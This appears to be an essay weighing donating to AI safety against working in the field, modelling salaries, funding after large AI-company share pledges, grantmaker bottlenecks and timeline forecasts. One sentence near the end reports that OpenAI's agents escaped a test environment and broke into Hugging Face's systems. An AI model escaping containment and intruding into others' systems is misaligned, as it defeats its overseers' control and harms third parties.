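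| Research scientist, AI Digest | $150,000–350,000 |
| Engineers, Survival and Flourishing Corp | $250,000–350,000 |
| Research post, METR | $250,000–450,000 |

The first range comes from 80,000 Hours. The Center for AI Safety's pay comes from the job site Jobera (2026), and AI Digest's comes from Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the pay at Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs grant rounds. The highest range comes from METR's *Member of technical staff research*, a March 2026 job advertisement that allows for much higher pay in exceptional cases. METR studies what AI systems can do without human help, and its *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI companies.

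Salaries are only part of c, since a researcher's computing can cost nearly as much as their pay. *The AI Alignment Funding Boom* (2026), a blog post by Granted AI, a company that serves grant applicants, reports that Anthropic's safety fellows receive $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month in computing. Over a full year, that would be about $200,000 for the person and $180,000 for the computing. The blog post is weak evidence, and the comparison doesn't apply to policy staff, who need hardly any computing.

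If overheads and management add 30% to pay, and researchers also need $180,000 of computing, the cheapest role in the table costs $117,000 a year, a research scientist paid $225,000 costs about $470,000, and a METR researcher paid $350,000 costs $635,000. For an average worker at a rate of 0.5, the break-even donation equals the annual cost, c, or $117,000 to $635,000. At a rate of 0.9, it is a ninth of that, or $13,000 to $71,000. The illustrative $200,000 suits a moderately paid job in policy or operations, but is well below the cost of a senior experimental researcher.

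Large grants also suggest high costs. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If each post costs $200,000 a year, the Redwood grant would pay for at least 175 people and the Epoch grant for about 113. If either group has fewer staff than that, it must be spending more per person. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to budget for more computing and for salaries high enough to attract the best people. More computing may make each researcher more productive. A raise for somebody who would have stayed anyway buys no extra work, so it increases c and lowers e.

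Donors can also pay for shorter or more junior work. Manifund's bulletin lists grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for people moving into AI safety or biosecurity full-time, and a fund that typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 to individuals and new projects. In one 2026 round, $1 million went to 33 projects, an average of about $30,000 each. Ryan Kidd of MATS put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 in late 2025.

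If a fellowship lasts three months, Kidd's figure comes to $163,000 for a year of a fellow's time. That is expensive for research by beginners, but the main purpose is to recruit and train people. If one in five extra fellows went on to a safety career they would not otherwise have had, each recruit would cost a donor a one-time $204,000. Other donors would then have to pay c every year to employ them.

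### How much people who earn to give donate

Among people who said they were earning to give in the 2020 Effective Altruism Survey, the last edition to ask directly about donations, the median donation was 4.58% of income and $2,000 in total. This confirms a forum commenter's recollection that the median for this group was about 5% of income. For all respondents, Rethink Priorities' *EAS2020 donation data* gives medians of 2.96% and $528.

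Earning to give usually means donating 20–50% of a salary. In the survey, only about 30% of those who described themselves as earning to give donated at least 10%, and nearly 13% gave nothing. If c is $200,000 and the conversion rate is 0.9, a $2,000 donation adds about 0.009 of a worker-year, or roughly two days of an average person's work. About a fifth of the group gave $20,000 or more, so roughly four in five gave less than the $22,000 needed to match an average safety worker even when funding is very scarce.

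The donations may be small partly because many respondents were new to the movement, and some were students or had just started earning. Others may have been saving to give later. Among those who had joined between 2009 and 2014, the median donation was about 20% of income and $20,000. Long-standing members may give more because their salaries have grown, but people who lost interest in donating are also less likely to answer the survey. Leaving out students doesn't raise the median much, though. In one edition of the survey, the median non-student earning to give had an income of $70,000 and donated $3,000.

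The figures cover all causes, not just AI safety, and they predate ChatGPT, so they may not describe today's donors. About 15% of respondents to the 2024 survey were earning to give, but the survey didn't cover how much they donated.

A few large donors give most of the money. For 2019, 1.3% of donors accounted for 60% of the survey's total, and the mean donation was 14 times the median. As with safety workers, a newcomer who knows nothing about their prospects should use the mean as their estimate. But someone choosing a career can usually predict their salary much better than the quality of their future research.

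People who plan to earn to give also have to estimate how likely they are to keep giving. In its early years, 80,000 Hours was very worried that people would take well-paid jobs and never donate. It has since seen many people keep their promises, and it recommends making a public pledge and having friends with similar aims to help with this. Someone who plans to give $200,000 a year but sees a 30% chance of giving nothing has an expected donation of $140,000 a year.

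### When a $50,000 worker equals a $50,000 donation

A safety researcher who earns $50,000 a year at a nonprofit is paid from other people's donations. A reader of Hassan's estimate admitted to having assumed that donating $50,000 a year does as much good as such a researcher. The assumption is natural, since the donation would pay for one, but it leaves out the donations already spent on the researcher's salary. If money converted perfectly into work, so that e was 1, the same salary would have hired somebody just as good, so an average researcher's net contribution would be zero and any donation would do more good.

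If the post costs $50,000 in total and donors pay for it, the rule holds when q is twice e, as it is for an average worker when e is 0.5. Matching the same worker would take a donation of $5,600 if e were 0.9, and $450,000 if e were 0.1. The rule also holds for an average worker whose salary comes from a company or a government, if e is 1 and the post would otherwise stay empty.

In practice, $50,000 is also too low for most of these jobs. Someone on that salary costs $65,000 with 30% overheads, and none of the advertised jobs above pays less than $90,000.

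The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on earning to give suggests a similar test, which is whether someone in a lucrative career could fund at least one nonprofit worker as competent as themselves. This test is right for someone whose alternative is a government job, but it is too strict by c for someone whose alternative is a donor-funded job, because turning down that job leaves its budget for somebody else.

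### Personal fit

How well a person would do in each career, compared with others who might take it, determines q in the safety job and D in the well-paid one.

A trader who could donate $500,000 a year might be a mediocre researcher, with a q of 0.8. At a rate of 0.5, the break-even donation is $120,000, so the trader should keep trading. This holds unless e is below 0.23. A doctoral student in machine learning might achieve three times as much as the average safety worker but be able to donate only $60,000. Matching the student's work would take $1 million a year at the same rate, so the student should take the safety job, and this holds at any plausible value of e.

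80,000 Hours gives an extreme example of poor fit, a corporate lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and volunteers for work that a charity could hire someone to do at the minimum wage. By working an extra hour at the law firm and donating the fee, the lawyer could pay for about 100 hours of the same work. The example depends on the work being easy to hire for. A lawyer with rare expertise in AI regulation might do far more good by advising a safety group than by paying for another hour of somebody else's time.

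People who are unsure of their fit can do what 80,000 Hours suggests and ask organisations they admire to choose between, say, a donation of $30,000 a year and their work without a donation. An employer who understands the question is estimating whether $30,000 is above the break-even for that person. With c at $200,000 and an average worker, the donation is worth more only if e is above 0.87. A rich employer can do little with more money and will usually prefer the person, so it makes sense to ask a poorer group as well before concluding that donations are worth little.

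### When donating is the better choice

People who want a safety job but can't get one have a simple choice between donating and contributing nothing to AI safety through their career. An adviser writing in *How to have an impact when the job market is not cooperating* describes such applicants, who can't understand why organisations that claim to be short of talent keep rejecting them.

Money is also easier to redirect than a trained specialist, and a donor can save it until better projects appear. This flexibility is worth most to people who are unsure which work reduces risk. The model omits this flexibility because it compares the two options in a single year.

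Some causes need money from many separate people. American law caps what each person can give to a political candidate, so Coefficient Giving's backers can't just give more. Anschell expects such donations to become relatively more valuable as AI money arrives, and Kaufman and Wise now prioritise political donations. Anschell also mentions 501(c)(4) organisations, American nonprofits that can lobby more freely than ordinary charities. Anthropic doesn't match its employees' gifts to them, the OpenAI Foundation seems unlikely to fund them, and some may not want most of their money to come from one large funder. For these recipients, e could be fairly high even when large funders have covered everything else.

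The same is true of some individuals and very new projects. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, who closed it in August 2026, said this was partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work. A private donor who knows a promising researcher can fund them without that friction. But small donors have fewer ways to use professional grantmakers. Coefficient Giving looks for partners who give more than $250,000 a year, and the private funds of Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, require more than $100,000. Somebody with $20,000 can still give to the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, or choose projects on Manifund.

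Some employers match their staff's donations, so a donor may need to give only half of D*. Anschell reports that Anthropic has matched early employees' donations three to one, so they would need to give only a quarter of D*. But working for an AI company may itself increase AI risk, and 80,000 Hours advises against taking a harmful job even if the donations seem to outweigh the harm.

### When working is the better choice

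Direct work beats donating for people with unusual skills, because donors can't easily buy more of what they do. It is also opening up to more kinds of people. Holden Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, told Wiblin that there is probably a way to help whatever somebody's skills are, whereas the field used to have room mainly for theorists and policy specialists. If he is right, fewer people can assume they have a low q.

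Skills and contacts also grow on the job. Suppose someone produces 30% as much as an average worker for two years, 70% for the next two, and 150% for the following six. Over ten years they average 1.1 times an average worker's output, so at a rate of 0.9 the break-even donation is about $44,000 a year. For the first two years alone, it is below zero. Judged only on those years, a newcomer should not have taken the job, though beginners also cost less than $200,000. Anschell adds that people who work in the field now may be able to fill senior posts later, when the field has more money but too few experienced people, and that managers give more responsibility to people they have come to trust.

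Founders have the clearest advantage over donors, because they create jobs that money alone would not. Suppose a founder builds an organisation of ten average workers, including the founder, for $2 million a year. At a rate of 0.5, that money would otherwise have produced five worker-years, so the organisation adds another five. A donor would have to give $2 million a year to add as many. If the other nine workers would have found equally useful safety jobs anyway, the founder deserves much less credit.

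Kaufman sees many projects that mainly need dedicated people to start them. Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and has invited would-be founders to apply for funding. Kidd says a tenth of MATS participants from before 2025 have founded AI safety organisations or teams. Founding one is therefore less rare than it sounds, although MATS is highly selective and many of those teams may be small.

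The case for direct work is weaker for ordinary workers, and people disagree about it. In *A rapid response to Celeste re E2G*, Nottingham disputes another blogger's claim that earning to give should be close to the default for people who are neither geniuses nor saints, arguing that there may be more new wealth than anyone knows how to spend. In the model's terms, the blogger is relying on a modest q and Nottingham on a low e, so they could agree about how good most people are at safety work and still give opposite advice.

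One AI safety researcher recalled almost going into finance, partly because of a vague feeling that donations were still somewhat good. That feeling made it harder to appreciate how much more direct work could do, and the researcher knew many mathematicians who were similarly tempted. Finance may be the right choice for some of them. A mathematician who would actually donate $500,000 a year, and would be an average safety researcher, does more good in finance if e is above 0.29. If they would be twice as good as the average researcher, finance is better only if e is above 0.57.

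## How much work extra money can buy after the 2026 windfall

The mathematician's choice between finance and safety research depends on e, the number of average worker-years produced by the money needed to fund one post. Nobody has measured e. It should be low in work that has plenty of money but few suitable people, and high in work that has plenty of suitable people but little money, so we first need to know how much money AI safety has.

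### What funders spend now

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. By September 2026, it was on course to commit more than $1 billion for the year. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's staff expected about $1 billion of the year's AI grants to come from Good Ventures, with more from dozens of other donors.

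Other donors give much less. One analyst estimated that donors would give AI safety nonprofits about $1.6 billion in 2026, including $1.2 billion through Coefficient Giving, and that the total had recently grown by about 60% a year.

At $200,000 a post, $1.6 billion would employ 8,000 people, and the field has only between 1,100 and a few thousand. The real surplus is smaller, because grants often cover several years and experimental researchers cost far more than $200,000. If the typical grant lasts two years, nonprofits are now spending half of what donors gave in 2025 and half of what they gave in 2026, or about $1.3 billion. At $470,000 each, the earlier estimate for a well-paid researcher with heavy computing needs, that pays for about 2,800 people.

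But nearly half of the field is non-technical and needs little computing, and AI companies pay many of the technical staff. So even before Anthropic went public, safety nonprofits as a group probably had more money than they could quickly spend on new jobs.

### What the AI companies' owners have promised

Anthropic priced its first public shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at that price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Earlier in the year, when private investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the same pledges at about $38 billion.

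The founders have not settled who will get the money or when. In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) notes that the company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force.

Other Anthropic money is more definite. The company has already put 5% of its shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic wholly owns the fund and has announced no timetable for spending from it. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a share-donation scheme. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff pledge, and one for each that newer staff pledge. TechCrunch's estimate, converted to the offer price, is about $20 billion in pledged shares and $46 billion in matching shares.

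The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that used to control OpenAI outright, has made no comparable pledge because it already owns its shares. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) valued the foundation's 26% stake at about $220 billion in May.

| Source | Value | How firm it is | When money can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | $112 billion | Revocable pledge | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
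| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Company has contributed the shares | No timetable |
| Anthropic's employees, with matching | $66 billion | Pledged shares and a company match | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | Foundation owns the shares | At least $1 billion planned for 2026 |

These sums total $468 billion, but they rise and fall with share prices. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. The fund, the employees' pledges and the match together lost $12 billion in value between an early price of $95 and that close.

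Charities can spend very little of the total yet. Most Anthropic employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares before spring. Those who then put them into donor-advised funds, which are accounts for money set aside for charity, have no deadline for passing the money on. Meanwhile, the company has committed $200 million to research on AI and jobs, $150 million to a fellowship that places young workers in nonprofits, and $50 million to charities around San Francisco. It has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, an advocacy group that wants safeguards on AI. Only that last gift is close to AI safety, and the group also campaigns on child safety and support for workers.

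### How much of it may reach AI safety

The most widely quoted forecast comes from Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. In May, before the Public Benefit Fund existed, she counted about $370 billion held by the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees. If they gave away 10% a year, charities would receive $37 billion annually. Her annual figure approaches $100 billion if valuations double and donors give faster, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

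The 10% figure is the least certain. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich says that after earlier booms even wealthy people gave only about 1–1.5% a year. At that rate, $370 billion would yield $4–6 billion a year. In the same conversation, Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, called 10% "not a crazy assumption", though he thought the range of possible outcomes was very wide. Reich also thought donors might give faster if they expect AI to bring abundance within ten or twenty years, since they would have little reason to save money for afterwards.

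The OpenAI Foundation could be slow to spend too. The $1 billion it plans to spend is less than half a percent of its stake in OpenAI. Berger suspects it will eventually become a private foundation, which by law would have to pay out 5% a year, or about $11 billion. *$1 billion is not enough* argues that even spending $20 billion a year would use only about 13% of the foundation's eventual wealth if the stake keeps growing fast.

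Nobody knows what share of this money will go to AI safety. The table applies three payout rates to the full $468 billion and shows how many billions of dollars AI safety would get each year at three possible shares.

| Payout per year | 5% goes to AI safety | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.35 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 4.7 | 9.4 |

Donors already give about $1.6 billion a year. The windfall would less than double the field's funding at the historical payout rate, whichever share is right, and more than double it at Ransohoff's rate.

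There are good reasons to expect a small share. Roughly half of the money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which has hired one of Coefficient Giving's staff to lead work on AI for treating disease, although it also has a programme on resilience to AI. Global health and animal charities are seeking donations from Anthropic's employees. Berger expects well under half of the new donors to defer to organisations like his. When Smith (2026) asked him in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* how big Coefficient Giving would become, he said they had "basically no idea".

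Some people doubt that the founders will donate what they have pledged. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, wouldn't "bet the farm" on the forecasts, given what became of earlier billionaires' pledges. A sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum offered to bet at even odds that Dario Amodei would donate less than $1 billion before June 2027. The sceptic seems likely to win, now that the founders can't sell most of their shares until after that date. Others trust the founders more. David Callahan, who edits *Inside Philanthropy*, asked *Transformer* what else they would do with all that money.

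Another worry is that the money will pay for research that AI companies would do anyway. People who hold Anthropic shares tend to think that the companies can make powerful AI safe without stopping its development, so they may fund that research and avoid campaigns that could slow the companies down. The analyst who estimated this year's giving shares some of this pessimism and guessed that only 17% of the founders' equity would go to useful safety work. That would still be about $24 billion, or $2.4 billion a year for a decade.

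The same analyst still thinks extra money is valuable, and guesses that another $1 million has about a 1.5 in a million chance of preventing AI takeover. That is roughly $670,000 per microdoom, which is between Sempere's estimate for technical research and what other people said they would pay, both of which are also guesses.

### Why money does not turn straight into work

Before a donation pays anyone to do safety work, someone has to start a project and someone has to evaluate it, and both kinds of people are scarce.

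By one count, only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously assess AI safety grants. If they handle this year's $1.6 billion, each will be responsible for $27–53 million. The middle estimate in the table above is for another $2.3 billion a year, which would require nearly 80 more grantmakers at $30 million each.

Coefficient Giving's experience suggests that assessing projects was the obstacle. Its technical safety team roughly tripled, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. A staff member reported that the good done per dollar had stayed about the same. If the team had been running out of good projects, the extra grants should have looked worse than the earlier ones. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because grantmakers were judging their own grants and few of the projects had finished.

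Luke Muehlhauser, who works there, says a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that when the organisation hires one fewer grantmaker, the money usually stays in an account for another year. At $200,000 a post, $30 million pays for 150 posts. If e is 0.5, one grantmaker brings 75 worker-years of safety work forward by a year. Bringing work forward isn't the same as creating it, and the people who do the work deserve much of the credit, but few donors could have as large an effect.

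*Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, also by Coefficient Giving's staff, argues that perhaps most activities that would make advanced AI go better have no significant project working on them, because funders receive no promising applications. Its examples include policy work in neglected countries, better specifications of how AI models should behave, and security software for AI developers. The staff have therefore started planning projects themselves and recruiting people to run them. This takes far more of their time per dollar than assessing applications, and they had to close an open call for proposals to make room for it.

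New organisations also need years to grow. One forum commenter objected to talk of preparing for the windfall, arguing that nobody can hire staff until the money is in the account. Another added that new lobbying groups usually can't use millions of dollars well in their first couple of years. Some groups have too few supervisors to take on juniors they could afford. GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, faces a simpler version of this problem. Its recipients need mobile phones, so it has spent this year building up a supply, which takes less time than developing experienced research managers.

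For an ordinary donor, the route a donation takes therefore matters almost as much as its size. If a fund's staff already have more money than they can assess grants for, another $50,000 will mostly sit unspent for now, so e is close to zero this year. If a donor knows a researcher well enough to judge their work and gives them $50,000 that no fund had considered giving, the donor supplies the judgement as well as the money, so e could be high.

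### Where smaller donors still matter

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) called for other funders to join the organisation. Coefficient Giving reportedly estimated that the projects it recommends to outside donors do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. The estimate predates the windfall, and the multiple will fall if enough new donors follow the recommendations, but some kinds of work are hard for any large funder to support.

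Donors to 501(c)(4) lobbying groups get no tax deduction, and foundations find it awkward to support these groups. *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* argues that AI safety has far too little money for them, but plenty for ordinary charities, which can do only limited lobbying. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while eleven large technology companies spent over $105 million. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because those companies lobby about many things besides AI. A fairer comparison is with OpenAI, which spent $2.99 million, nearly ten times as much as the Center's lobbying arm.

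Tax makes the choice between charities and lobbying groups harder for big donors. Someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity saves about $341,000 in tax, so the gift costs them about $659,000. Giving $659,000 to a lobbying group is better only if lobbying does at least 1.5 times as much good per dollar. For an early Anthropic employee whose charitable gifts are matched three to one, lobbying would have to do about six times as much good, leaving aside tax on the shares. Since 2026, Americans can't deduct charitable gifts that total less than 0.5% of their income, so very small gifts cost the same either way. People who earn to give donate far more than 0.5%, so the tax difference still affects them.

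One reader noted that Coefficient Giving had made more policy grants in 2025 than the essay counted. Another thought the important distinction was between advocacy and research, since ordinary charities that campaign about extinction are short of money too. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* similarly blames the closure of the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group, partly on funders who prefer research, though it concedes that the centre made hiring mistakes.

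A third reader, with five or six years of lobbying experience and good contacts in government, had found only one or two suitable AI safety jobs in Britain after searching for most of a year. If there are many people like this, lobbying groups could hire quickly with more money, and e would be close to 1. One person's experience is weak evidence, but the leaders surveyed in February 2026 also ranked advocacy first among the areas needing more resources.

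The funding shortage may be easing, at least for moderate groups. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action is about 130 times what the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent on lobbying in 2025. Some groups also don't accept small gifts. ControlAI, for example, which briefs politicians about extinction risk, accepts only donations of $100,000 or more.

Political candidates are different, because the cap on individual gifts applies to billionaires too. In the discussion of *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, estimated in October 2025 that some gifts to politicians and political committees did five times as much good as gifts to the best lobbying groups. That was a year before the midterm elections, and the multiple is presumably lower just after an election. Some political committees also don't need small donors. Super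 PACs, which campaign independently of candidates, can take unlimited sums, and one that the AI industry supports has raised $125 million.

Critics of the AI companies can expect little money from people whose wealth consists of AI shares. Transformer names Evitable, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, as unlikely to benefit much. The head of PauseAI's American branch has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. Berger says Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Its main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic, but moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally.

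Other groups turn down money from the AI industry. METR refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and told Transformer that it had been stricter in practice. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, doesn't take personal donations from employees of the leading AI companies, so it could accept $50,000 from an engineer at a bank but not from an engineer at Anthropic. Epoch AI does accept money from the companies.

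Think tanks outside the United States sometimes avoid American funders for a similar reason. In his 2025 review, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, Todd estimated that there were probably more than 20 of them. A local donor could support them without making them look like foreign projects.

### What e might be in each kind of work

This evidence is too thin to measure e, but it suggests a ranking. The rates below are guesses that fit that ranking. The last column gives the yearly donation that would match an average worker in a donor-funded $200,000 post in the same kind of work.

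| Kind of work | Plausible e | Break-even donation |
|---|---|---|
| Established technical groups that large funders support | 0.1–0.3 | $470,000–1.8 million |
| New projects and individuals the donor knows well | 0.4–0.7 | $86,000–300,000 |
| Groups that refuse AI-industry money | 0.4–0.8 | $50,000–300,000 |
| Lobbying groups and critics of AI companies | 0.6–0.9 | $22,000–133,000 |

Candidates' campaigns are left out because they spend much of their money on advertising, so worker-years are the wrong unit. A donor would have to guess directly how much a campaign lowers the risk.

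People can donate to a different kind of work from the kind they would do themselves, and this can greatly change how much they need to give. Take an average technical researcher at an established group, where e is 0.2. If the researcher leaves, the $200,000 that paid for the post brings back only a fifth of a worker-year. Making up the other four fifths by donating to technical research would take $800,000 a year. But if e is 0.8 in lobbying, and a year of lobbying lowers the risk as much as a year of research, $200,000 a year donated to lobbying is enough. If a year of lobbying lowers the risk twice as much as a year of research, $100,000 is enough, and if it lowers the risk a quarter as much, $800,000 is needed.

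So whether AI safety has more money than it can use depends on the part of the field. The two pessimistic views of the windfall also have different effects on e. If the founders give their money to malaria nets and universities, e stays about the same in every row. If they give it to inoffensive research, e falls further in the top row and hardly changes in the bottom one, which strengthens the case for taking a well-paid job and donating to critics and lobbyists.

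A crash in AI shares would push the rates up. TNW warns that as these shares come to fund independent scrutiny of AI, a fall in their price would cut the budget for it. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in researchers from Redwood Research and METR to investigate. Redwood depends on philanthropy, so far mostly from a Facebook fortune. If such groups come to depend on Anthropic shares, a donor who works in medicine or law would be unusually useful in a slump, because donors at AI companies would be short of money at the same time as the other funders.

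A forum commenter recalled that something similar happened when FTX's founders suddenly began funding AI safety. Many people left well-paid jobs to start organisations, but within months the money had vanished, and more people than before were competing for the old level of funding. Anthropic has real products and revenue, and courts are unlikely to claw back gifts of honestly earned shares as they did with FTX's grants. But someone who resigns this winter because of the pledges is still relying on shares that their owners mostly can't sell yet and that the founders remain free to keep.

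## How short timelines and AI labour change both paths

The break-even model compares one year of work with one year of giving, but few people can immediately work as effectively or give as much as they eventually could. A newcomer to safety research may need years of training, and a newcomer to finance or software needs years to reach a high salary. How much this delay matters depends on how long people can still influence the outcome. This decisive period could end with a catastrophe, with someone making advanced AI safe, or with AI systems taking over the work that people would otherwise have done or funded.

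Suppose the period has a 30% chance of ending each year. The chance that it is still going after two years of preparation is then 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Someone who starts today can expect about 3.3 years of useful work, counting the year in which the period ends, while someone who trains for two years first can expect 1.6. The training therefore has to double their output to be worthwhile. The table gives the chance that the period is still going when the preparation ends.

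| Yearly chance that the period ends | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 91% | 84% | 76% |
| 10% | 81% | 66% | 53% |
| 30% | 49% | 24% | 12% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 2% |

Donors lose time in the same way. At 30%, an engineer who already gives $125,000 a year can expect to give about $417,000 before the period ends. A graduate who gives $5,000 in the first year, $20,000 in the second, $50,000 in the third and $125,000 a year after that can expect to give $186,000, less than half as much. At 4.4%, the graduate can expect to give about 90% as much as the engineer.

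Short timelines favour whichever path a person can start now. If someone could start either path at full capacity tomorrow, a shorter period reduces both totals by the same fraction, so the break-even donation stays the same.

### How long the period may last

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, roughly meaning that a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

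Their main evidence was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters inferred that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November had been under 4% even in their most aggressive model. That August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines were only slightly shorter than before.

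The team checked the new forecast with several simple extrapolations, which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's figure, the median was February 2027. They published in a hurry and have not worked out why the model had been so wrong, which is a reason to be careful with its new output.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think people were reading too much into them. Anthropic has probably given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which could explain a good part of the acceleration. An AI that is superhuman at AI research might still need slow data collection in other fields before it could beat experts there, and METR's report has no evidence on that step. Mowshowitz (2026), in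 *Quickly, There’s No Time*, takes a middle position and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Toby Ord gave a more cautious forecast in *Broad Timelines* in March 2026. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Because experts disagree so much, he thinks people should plan for the whole range instead of choosing a side. He kept the same median in his 2 July interview with Wiblin for *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), though he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

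Ord had not seen METR's report in July, and cautious forecasters have done badly recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but a forecaster who expected whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. However, 18 months is a short record, and most of it concerns what AI can do rather than when people lose the ability to influence AI.

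If the arrival of such AI ends the decisive period, the AI Futures Project's estimates of 35–65% convert to a yearly chance of about 31–60%. Ord gives a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, or about 4.4% a year. The 30% used in the example is close to the AI Futures Project's lowest estimate and far above Ord's.

People who are torn between the two should average the chances of still having time, not the yearly rates. If the yearly chance of the period ending is equally likely to be 45% or 4.4%, the chance that it lasts six more years is 3% on the first view and 76% on the second, for an average of 40%. A single averaged rate of about 25% a year would give only 18%. Long projects therefore look better to someone unsure than to someone confident in a middling forecast. Mowshowitz likewise rejects both plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans with no fallback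 if AI takes longer.

### When work on the risk is worth most

Ord's 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* asks whether people should work on reducing existential risk early or late. The main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. When a danger is decades away, nobody can tell which part of it matters most, so early researchers may study the wrong problem or one that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later.

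Other work is better done early. Training people and correcting the direction of a whole field are both useful for longer if they happen sooner. Recruiting can compound, so an early hour spent on it might produce a hundred hours of later work. Research in which each stage depends on the last also needs an early start, though Ord was least certain about that. He advised people to focus on building skills, supporters and influence for the next decade and to do more of the specialist research afterwards.

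He assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. Someone who now expects superhuman AI within two years should draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same argument, because the danger would be close enough to study directly and a movement would have little time to grow. If recruits need two years of training, a loss of 30% a year removes about half their expected contribution before they begin.

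Ord, whose median date for AI's arrival is 2038, still thinks slow projects can be worthwhile. He reckons a book takes about five years to have an effect, so a one-in-five chance of AI arriving first leaves 80% of its value. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, he guesses it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for timelines.

He also points out that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which can matter more than the deadline. In the headcount version of the earlier logarithmic model, if the field grows by 25% a year, someone who joins in two years contributes 64% as much at the margin as someone who joins today. Ord's 4.4% annual risk of being too late would, on its own, leave 91%, so growth in the field reduces the newcomer's contribution far more than the deadline does. If that risk were 30% a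 year, the two effects together would leave 31%.

In its 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours asked leaders of effective altruism organisations how many years later two equally able people could arrive and together still be as valuable as their last good hire. The median of 24 answers was two years, which means that a hire delayed by two years loses half their value. This implies a discount rate of 41% a year, which has nearly the same effect as a 30% yearly chance that the period ends. The middle 80% of answers implied rates from 12% to 169%.

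Survey respondents also estimated what donation in three years would be worth as much as $100,000 now. The median answer implied a discount rate of 16% a year, at which $100,000 now is worth about $156,000 in three years. The mean rate was 28%, and six respondents' rates were above 50%.

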